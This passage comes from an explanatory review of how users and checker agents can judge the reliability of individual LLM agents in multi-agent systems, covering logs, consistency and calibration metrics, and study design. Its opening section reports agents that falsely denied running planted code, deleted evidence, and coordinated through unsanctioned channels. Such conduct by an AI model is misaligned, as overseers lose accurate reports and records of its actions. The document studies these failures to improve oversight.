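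*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) shows why the record should be independent of the agent. In 62 trials that triggered a planted security problem, only 13 final reports mentioned it, and some of those falsely denied that the agent had run the planted code. Agents also sometimes deleted or overwrote the evidence, so it was missing from the files left at the end, but a separate history of file system changes still contained it. A developer who shows users a list of changed files should therefore build it from such a history rather than from a snapshot taken when the agent finishes.

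The usual objection to logs is that someone has to read them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies in which people found action traces cumbersome to verify. An interface meant to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

The measurement that Smyth and colleagues used suggests a shorter display. Their software counted the files that reached the agent and did not rely on a model's opinion. An interface could show that count beside the agent's summary, for example "Opened 14 of 20 files". Web research has no such total, so "Opened 9 pages" wouldn't tell the manager whether nine was enough. She would learn more from a list of pages that the search agent opened but the report does not cite, because that list would include the trade association's page. None of these studies tested either display on users.

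Computers produce such records cheaply. The larger costs are the reader's time and the care that a company must take with logs full of confidential material. The records also have gaps:

- A log can show that the page with the 40,000 figure reached the search agent, but not why the agent dropped the figure. The agent can supply a reason afterwards, but Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, list after-the-fact rationalisation, where the stated reasoning does not match the process behind the output, among the ways agents fail.
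- Opening a file is not the same as reading it, and neither shows that the conclusion is right.
- Sub-agents' actions may be in a different place. Smyth and colleagues had to collect them from separate session records before they could measure anything.
- In 2026, agents that were supposed to run in isolation coordinated through channels their developers had not sanctioned, an incident Smyth and colleagues also mention, so a displayed conversation between agents may be incomplete.

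A log of a finished run stays accurate about that run, whatever happens to the model later. The web pages it links to can change, so the log should include copies of them. Users can't predict from the log how well the agents will do on the next report.

### A measured track record

For the next report, the manager needs to know how the agents usually perform. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a success rate alone is not enough. They measure four properties: consistency, predictability, robustness (whether an agent still performs well despite technical faults, changed data formats and reworded requests), and safety (how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results).

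Outcome consistency is about whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If there are $T$ tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed, then

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. The first always succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, so it scores 1. The second succeeds 60% of the time on every task, so it scores 0.04. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't do the same for the second because it is equally likely to fail at any of them.

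An agent can be highly consistent and still be wrong. A search agent that finds the misleading press release every time also scores 1. Other measures compare the kinds of action an agent takes from run to run, their order, and how much the runs cost.

Predictability is about whether an agent's stated confidence foretells success. Rabanser and colleagues report calibration and AUROC, both explained earlier, and combine the two qualities in a score based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts:

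$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(c_i - y_i\right)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence on task $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. The two search agents in the first section are equally accurate and perfectly calibrated, but the one that always stated 80% confidence scores 0.84, while the one that stated lower confidence in its doubtful answers scores 0.93.

Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks five times. Overall reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, although the models had become much more accurate. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.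 Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but their confidence did not get clearly better at separating successes from failures on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse.

Because stated confidence can mislead, Rabanser and colleagues propose research into whether users would calibrate their trust better if they saw measured reliability instead. They have not tested this, and it may not help. Accurate figures for each aid did not prevent spillover in the gauge experiments. An agent's average reliability also stays the same from report to report, whereas its stated confidence can vary with the difficulty of the question. A display could show both, for example "This agent stated 90%. When it has stated 90% in tests, it has been right 70% of the time."

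Testing has to cover every version of every agent. Running each of the 165 GAIA tasks five times takes 825 runs, and tests with reworded requests or injected faults add more. The results may not carry over to tasks unlike those in the test, such as a market report on a country with poor statistics. A sub-agent that the orchestrator creates for one job has no record of its own, so it can only be judged by the records of other agents with the same model and similar instructions.

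Track records also become outdated. Rabanser and colleagues note that a model update can change reliability in ways that accuracy does not reveal, that even a small change to a prompt can alter behaviour, and that an agent's tools and data can change when the agent itself has not. They recommend repeating the tests regularly. Suppose an agent has been right on 90% of 200 tasks when an update lowers its true reliability to 80%. After 50 more tasks, the running average would still be about 88%. Restarting the count at each update would exclude the outdated results, but 50 results leave the new figure uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. An interface should at least show how many results the figure is based on and which version of the agent produced them.

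### An agent that decides which agents to believe

The manager could also leave the judging to software. A separate agent can check the others' work, or the orchestrator can choose which sub-agents' results to accept. Orchestrators already make this choice whenever two results conflict and only one goes into the report.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tests how well language models make such decisions. Its benchmark has 324 scenarios with imperfect partners, and in each a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. Every scenario states the costs and the rules governing the partners' performance, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

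Seven models chose the best action in 80.9% to 99.0% of decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most accurate and got all three decisions right in 314 scenarios. In 32 scenarios no check was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. More than half of the unnecessary checks could not have improved any later decision, even if they had been free.

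Models that check a lot don't necessarily learn much about their partners. In 15 other scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more but gave better information for later decisions. In one of them, a model could reserve the routes of two advisers and learn only whether at least one had worked, or rely on a single adviser and learn whether that adviser was any good. Sonnet 5, which bought many needless checks, took the immediate saving instead in 14 of the 15. A "verified" label on a sub-agent's work is therefore weak evidence that the orchestrator has judged the sub-agent well.

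In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probability that each partner was reliable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight but made five new ones. Some errors evidently came from choosing the wrong action rather than from misjudging the partner.

A real orchestrator has a harder task because it isn't told how much harm a wrong sales figure would do or how the search agent's errors arise. Displayed model names and labels may also influence which sub-agents it relies on, as they did in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Orchestrators in that study acted on a risky sub-agent's response in an average of 72% of cases where another sub-agent had contradicted it.

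*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a trust-management system that judges messages between agents and keeps a record for each sender. It scores every message for six faults: factual error, contradiction, irrelevance, bias, lack of clarity and poor language. Small classifiers, trained to recognise the attention patterns that go with each fault, produce the scores from a model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token of its input. The system blocks a message if any score exceeds its limit, and it removes an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries exceed a limit.

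The researchers planted bad messages in systems of four to six agents. Their method caught between 77% and 90% of them, depending on the task, the arrangement of the agents and the type of attack. GPT-4o caught 50% to 68% when asked to rate the messages. On physics questions with the agents in a chain, one type of planted error raised the share of wrong answers from 42% to 63%, and the method reduced it to 47%. Using its records, the method identified every bad agent and removed no good ones.

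The system also blocked 7% to 10% of messages in runs that had no planted faults and reached the right answer. The paper reports a resulting accuracy loss of under 2%, but its results show error rates rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

These figures concern deliberate sabotage. A search agent that is right 95% of the time would never come near the 80% limit, so it would not stand out in the record. Its message about the 65,000 bikes is clear, relevant and well written, so only the test for factual error could flag it. When that score is inconclusive, the system consults a second model with access to Google, which might find the same press release.

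### Judging the judge

With a checking agent, the manager no longer has to know what each agent did, but she does have to know how good the checker is. That depends on the share of wrong reports it flags and the share of sound reports it flags by mistake.

Suppose the checker flags 80% of wrong reports and 10% of sound ones. With the reliabilities used earlier, 162 of 1,000 reports are wrong. The checker flags 130 of them and 84 sound ones. Of the 786 reports it passes, 32 are wrong, an error rate of about 4%, down from 16% without the checker. That is a large improvement if the 80% and 10% figures are right.

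The manager can't confirm the checker's error rates by following up only the reports it flags, because that would reveal false alarms but not missed errors. She also has to examine some of the reports that the checker passed, and only about one in 24 of those contains a mistake. A developer can get an answer sooner by deliberately adding errors to correct reports, though these may be easier to catch than natural ones.

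Users can judge a checker more easily than they can judge every agent when the checker's task is simpler than the agents'. Software can recalculate a growth rate or confirm that a cited page contains a number, and a person can verify either result in a minute. A checker that reviews the work of 16 sub-agents also builds up a track record much faster than any of them, and that record keeps growing if the developer replaces the sub-agents but doesn't change the checker.

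A checker does not make this easier if it makes the same mistakes as the agents. Rabanser and colleagues warn that monitoring agents have the same limits as the agents they supervise, so every monitor needs its own monitor. A checker that uses the same model and search engine as the search agent may also accept the 65,000. Its 80% detection rate is an average over all kinds of error, and the rate for this kind could be close to zero.

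Models may also accept too many unsupported statements when they check one another. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model compare agents' statements with the logs. A human reader then checked 99 of its verdicts and found 63 of the statements unsupported, 37 of which the model had accepted. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. Simple matching rules had failed to settle these statements, so they were harder than average, but those are the cases for which a developer would want a checking agent.

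An orchestrator is harder to judge than a separate checker because it also writes the report. If it rejects a sub-agent's result, the manager may never see that result and so can't check whether the rejection was right. The software could keep a list of rejected results for her to open.

Checking agents require further model calls and can do harm by blocking sound work. Their track record can go out of date if the developer updates the checker, or if the agents change and start making kinds of errors that are new to the checker. He, Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training examples for four of their six faults, and a newer model's mistakes may not resemble those examples.

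## How can one test whether an interface helps users trust the right agent?

A developer who adds agents' names or a warning about the sales figure to the manager's report needs to know whether the user now relies on the right parts of it. Higher trust doesn't show that the change worked, because an interface that makes a bad search agent look good also raises trust. The user's overall rating of the system can even be exactly right while her rating of every agent in it is wrong.

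### What a single score hides

Suppose the search agent is right 60% of the time and the other two agents 90%. Four invented users estimate how often each is right:

| User | Search (true 60%) | Analysis (true 90%) | Writing (true 90%) | Average | Mean gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 13 | undefined |
| Carla | 95 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 23 | −0.98 |
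| Dan | 30 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 1 |

The agents' true average is 80%, so an experimenter who asked only about the system would conclude that Ana, Ben and Carla were equally well informed. But Carla trusts the worst agent most. The mean gap between her estimates $t_i$ and the true reliabilities $r_i$ of the $N$ agents reveals the problem:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|t_i - r_i|$$

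The correlation of $t_i$ with $r_i$ across agents measures whether a user can tell good agents from bad ones. Dan has the largest gap but a perfect correlation, so he would check the right agent first. With only three agents, small changes in a user's estimates can change the correlation a lot. For example, changing estimates of 80, 82 and 78 to 78, 82 and 80 raises it from 0 to 0.87. Experimenters should therefore average the correlation over many users and report the gap beside it.

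Task accuracy can hide the same kind of error. Suppose the search and analysis agents each make 100 claims, of which 60 and 90 are right. Ben accepts all 200 and so makes 150 correct decisions. Eva judges every search claim correctly, but she rejects all 10 of the analysis agent's wrong claims and 50 of its right ones. She also makes 150 correct decisions. Two rates for each agent $i$ tell them apart:

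$$\text{false acceptance}_i = \frac{\text{wrong outputs from } i \text{ that the user accepts}}{\text{all wrong outputs from } i}$$

$$\text{false rejection}_i = \frac{\text{right outputs from } i \text{ that the user rejects}}{\text{all right outputs from } i}$$

Ben accepts every incorrect output from both agents. Eva's only error is that she rejects 56% of the analysis agent's correct outputs. Ben needs a warning about the search agent, but that warning would not help Eva.

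Opposite errors also cancel out in real data. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 crowd workers advice from one, three or five AI advisers. In one task, participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. When participants' first answers differed from the majority of three advisers, their final answers were right 57% of the time if the advisers were unanimous and 48% if one dissented, not a significant difference. But unanimity made participants more likely to switch to a correct majority (59%, up from 37%) and less likely to keep their own correct answer against a wrong majority (32%, down from 65%).

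### Spillover as a ratio

Suppose the search agent gets worse halfway through an experiment. Trust in it drops by 30 points, and trust in the two unchanged agents drops by 12:

$$\text{spillover ratio} = \frac{\text{average drop for the unchanged agents}}{\text{drop for the failing agent}} = \frac{12}{30} = 0.4$$

A ratio of 0 means component-specific trust, 1 means fully system-wide trust, and a negative ratio means contrast. If a user gives weight $w$ to the average of all $N$ agents, as in the earlier formula, the ratio equals $w/(N-(N-1)w)$. A ratio of 0.4 implies a weight of 0.67 with three agents but 0.84 with eight, so the same ratio reflects more pooling in a larger system.

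Ratings may also drift as people tire or get used to the system. If ratings fall by 5 points in a comparison group whose agents never change, the corrected ratio is 7/25, or 0.28. The ratio is also unstable when the failing agent loses little trust. If someone's ratings drop by 1 point for that agent and 3 for the others, their ratio is 3. Dividing the group's average drops is safer than averaging everyone's ratios. The experimenter should still publish each person's drops, because assimilation and contrast can cancel out in an average.

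### What could the user have known?

Whether a spillover ratio of 0.4 is too high depends on what the interface shows. Suppose agents A, B and C are right 95%, 90% and 70% of the time, and A then falls to 65%. A user who learns which claims were wrong, but not which agent made them, can only justify giving all three agents the same estimate, 85% before the change and 75% after it. Her spillover ratio should be 1, and her mean gap before the change can't be expected to fall much below 10 points. A user who also sees which agent made each claim can eventually bring both the ratio and the gap close to zero. A ratio of 0.4 is therefore too low for the first user and too high for the second. An experimenter who compared both users' estimates with the true reliabilities would blame the first user for errors she made because the interface didn't show which agent made each claim.

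*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to decisions. It compares participants with a rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff. If the information on the screen makes a claim 95% likely to be right, accepting it can be the best decision even when the claim turns out to be wrong. The usual definition of appropriate reliance and the two acceptance rates above would still count that acceptance as a mistake.

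In their framework, people first give their own answer, and reliance means choosing the AI's answer when the two differ. The manager has no sales figure of her own, so for her the choice is between accepting and checking. Suppose accepting a right claim earns 10 points and accepting a wrong one loses 20. A check costs 5 points and always leads to the right answer, so it earns 5 overall. Accepting a claim from an agent with reliability $r$ earns $30r - 20$ on average. The best possible results, in points per claim, are:

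| | Before A gets worse | After A gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Without attribution | Accept everything: 5.5 | Check everything: 5.0 |
| With attribution, once the user knows the agents | Accept A and B, check C: 6.8 | Accept B, check A and C: 5.7 |

Attribution can add at most 1.3 points per claim before the change and 0.7 after it. An experimenter should calculate this maximum first, because with badly chosen payoffs the two rows would be equal and no interface could show a benefit. Guo and colleagues found a similar flaw in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by combining its judgments with theirs.

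They also split people's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from accepting too much or too little overall, and discrimination loss comes from accepting the wrong items. Suppose that, before the change, a user who sees attribution accepts claims from A and C and checks those from B. She accepts the ideal share of claims, two-thirds, but trusts the wrong agent, so she earns 4.8 points per claim instead of 6.8. All of the difference is discrimination loss. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test, they found that participants relied on the AI too much, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting its answers to the wrong questions.

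### Asking people about trust

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, five about distrust ("The agent is deceptive") and seven about trust ("The agent is reliable"). The standard method is to reverse the scores for the distrust statements and then add all 12 scores together.

*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) pooled 503 questionnaires that 91 people had completed in six US Army studies. The answers formed two related but distinct groups, trust and distrust. In all four trials of one 20-person study, the trust answers tracked how reliable participants thought the agent was, while the distrust answers did so in only one trial. In an experiment about which agent is reliable, a single score for the whole scale therefore mixes in distrust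 answers, which mostly measure something else.

The case for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes is less certain than Wright and colleagues suggest. Their tests reject the two-factor model as an exact description of the answers, although they say it fits well. The five distrust statements are also the negative ones, and they all come first, so habits in answering negative statements could partly explain why the answers separate into two factors.

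Researchers also disagree about whether different kinds of agent need different questionnaires. In *Old Wine in New Bottles*, Esterwood, Bhatti and Robert set out both sides for robots. The case for separate scales is that people judge humans by their ability, integrity and benevolence but judge technology by its performance, process and purpose, so asking whether a plain machine is benevolent may confuse respondents. The case against is that three popular scales, one designed for people, one for automation and one for robots, contain much the same statements, most of which concern ability, benevolence or integrity. A common scale would also let researchers compare studies. Esterwood and colleagues see no compelling reason to prefer either approach until someone tests the scales on different kinds of agent.

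An experimenter can avoid much of this dispute by asking users how many of the search agent's next 100 claims will be right, which has a correct answer. The question makes sense whether an agent has a human name or is labelled "search tool". It also needs only one answer per agent, while the 12 statements would take 36 answers for three agents each time the experimenter asks.

A study that asks about trust in each agent separately also needs to test directly whether the effects on those ratings differ. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) and *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) both measured trust in a human expert, an AI assistant and the team separately. In the second study, the expert's performance significantly affected trust in the expert, but not trust in the AI or the team. The paper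 notes that this doesn't establish a larger effect for the expert than for the AI, because it didn't test the difference directly. Similarly, if trust drops significantly for the failing agent but not for the others, that doesn't prove component-specific trust.

### Watching what people do

People may not choose the agent they say they prefer. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants read advice from several AI advisers and preferred an adviser whose reasoning matched their values over one whose decisions did. This preference was 9.7 percentage points smaller when they chose an adviser for new tasks.

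Checking is a more direct measure. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), a study of language models working in teams, defines trust as how much less a model checks a teammate with a good record than a copy of the model with no memory does, when checking uses up resources. After one failure, some models checked more closely only the teammate that had failed, while others became warier of the whole team. An experimenter could measure the same thing in people. If participants go from checking 20% of the failing agent's claims to 60%, and from 20% of the others' to 36%, the spillover ratio for checking is 16/40, or 0.4. This measure works only if the agents don't build on each other's output, since otherwise the extra checks on the other agents are sensible.

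When agents give numbers, an experimenter can estimate how much weight each one receives. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 people made a forecast, saw numerical advice and then gave a final forecast. With two AI sources, the model is

$$\text{final} = w_0 \times \text{initial} + w_1 \times \text{advice}_1 + w_2 \times \text{advice}_2$$

Participants kept about a third of the weight on their initial forecast and gave some to each source. Comparing the sources' weights shows which one influenced participants more, without the need to ask them about trust.

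Users' behaviour also depends on the stakes, so observing it can't entirely replace asking them questions. Experimenters who record both a user's estimate and her decision can tell whether she misjudged the agent or judged it correctly but still chose poorly.

### What recent studies measured

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much people rely on each agent when several language-model agents divide up a task, though some come close. Tsuchiya and Baba defined reliance as following the majority, and all their advisers were exactly 70% accurate, so there was no better adviser to find. The advisers were simple statistical models, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Liu and Sinchaisri estimated how much weight people gave each source, but the sources were numbers the researchers controlled, with labels such as "personal AI". Rapp and colleagues used real language-model agents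 but asked about trust in the system as a whole.

In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people command aircraft in a naval game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Half of the participants saw each adviser's confidence. The researchers recorded what participants decided and how long they took, and asked them to rate their trust in each adviser after every game. Participants often failed to identify which decisions had led to a bad result and tended to blame one of the advisers. However, the advisers were not language models, and participants always knew which one had given which advice. The experiment also used poorly trained advisers only in the easy games, so the advisers' quality changed with the difficulty.

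### A study that would answer the question

Participants could each judge 20 short market reports. Every report would contain six separate claims, two from each of agents A, B and C. All three agents would do the same kind of work, so that the content of a claim doesn't reveal who made it, and none would use another's output. A would start out 95% reliable, B 90% and C 70%, and A would later drop to 65%. The experimenter would randomly assign the on-screen names to the agents, and would tell participants that there are three agents but not how reliable each is.

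A different group would use each of four versions of the interface:

1. The claims alone.
2. The claims with the name of the agent that made each one.
3. The claims with a confidence score for each one.
4. The claims with both names and scores.

The agents' confidence scores would be calibrated at first. Agent A's accuracy would then fall, as could happen after a model update, but its scores would stay as high as before. Only people who see both the agents' names and their scores could learn that A's scores are no longer reliable. People who see only the scores couldn't tell which ones are A's, so they would have to discount every agent's scores.

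People also need to find out when an agent is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half of the time. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. After each report, the proposed study should therefore show every group which claims were wrong. Since real users seldom get such feedback, a follow-up could give it for only one report in five.

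Participants would accept, check or leave out each claim, with the payoffs above and nothing for leaving it out. Checking would have a stated price, as in the scenarios by Chu and Huang. Participants would estimate each agent's reliability at the start and after reports 8, 14 and 20. Agent A would become less reliable after report 8 for half of each group and after report 14 for the rest. Between reports 8 and 14, the estimates from participants whose agent A had not yet changed would show how much estimates drift without a change in reliability.

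The experimenter would mainly measure the mean gap, the spillover ratio, the two acceptance rates for each agent, the points earned compared with the best possible for that version, and the time spent reading and checking. Time matters because a display could improve people's decisions but take so long to read that checking every claim would be quicker. Estimates of the false acceptance rate will be least precise for the best agents because they make few errors. B makes only about four in its 40 claims, so the experimenter can estimate its rate for a group but only very roughly for one person.

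### How many people would it take?

Suppose the main comparison is how far trust in the two unchanged agents falls within six reports of A's decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two versions, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. With $d = 0.4$, that is 98 per group and 392 in all. Jones and colleagues had to exclude 17 of the 140 students in their first experiment, and at that rate the study should recruit about 450.

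The effect size of $d = 0.4$ is an assumption. Wright and colleagues reported differences of 0.45 and 0.62 between versions of one agent, but they tested only 20 people, and significant results from small samples tend to overstate the effect. If the drop in trust varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, 0.4 means 6 points. Perfect use of attribution could achieve an effect of at most about 10 points, since a user without it should lower every estimate from 85% to 75%. If the standard deviation is 20, detecting the same 6-point effect takes 175 people per group, so a pilot study should measure the standard deviation first. To test whether attribution has a larger effect when people also see confidence scores, the study would need 196 people per group even at $d = 0.4$.

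### Threats to validity

Recordings of real agents would be better than scripted agents with invented errors, if the experimenter selects recordings in which each agent makes the intended share of errors. An experiment with recordings would still not measure the effect of an orchestrator that argues back. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with a language model were much more persuasive than fixed hints.

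Replacing human participants with language models would be cheap but risky. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared models simulating users with real people. In one comparison, changing the subject of the question altered people's reliance on confidently worded answers by 3.1 percentage points, while for five models the change ranged from −7.6 to +15.4 points. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2026) found that models' answers to a trust questionnaire poorly predicted how they behaved towards each other, and some correlations were strongly negative. Simulated users may help to find faults in the test procedure, but they can't show how much an interface helps people.

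Crowd workers risk little by accepting a wrong claim. Parakh and Feigh paid participants between $15 and $25 depending on performance, and the proposed study could also pay participants for the points they earn. The stakes would still be lower than in a decision about a factory, so a smaller study with analysts who use such reports at work would be a useful check.

A single session can overstate or understate how much an interface helps. People may study a display closely only because it is new, or they may need more than an hour to learn how to use it. Asking some participants to return over several days would separate these effects. Participants will also bring opinions of AI formed elsewhere. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. The estimates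 at the start of the study would show how much participants' expectations differ.

Developers will probably have replaced the models in the study by the time it is published. The comparison between displays may hold as long as agents make similar errors and state their confidence similarly, but a new model can change both. The experimenter should release the tasks, recordings and code so others can repeat the study with newer agents.

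The results would also apply only to agents that supply information. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observes that most trust research has this limit because it covers systems that recommend or inform rather than act. The manager can check a sales figure before she uses it, but she can't check an order before it goes to a supplier if the agent has already sent it. For agents that act, the experimenter would have to measure which actions people approve in advance and which they let an agent take alone.
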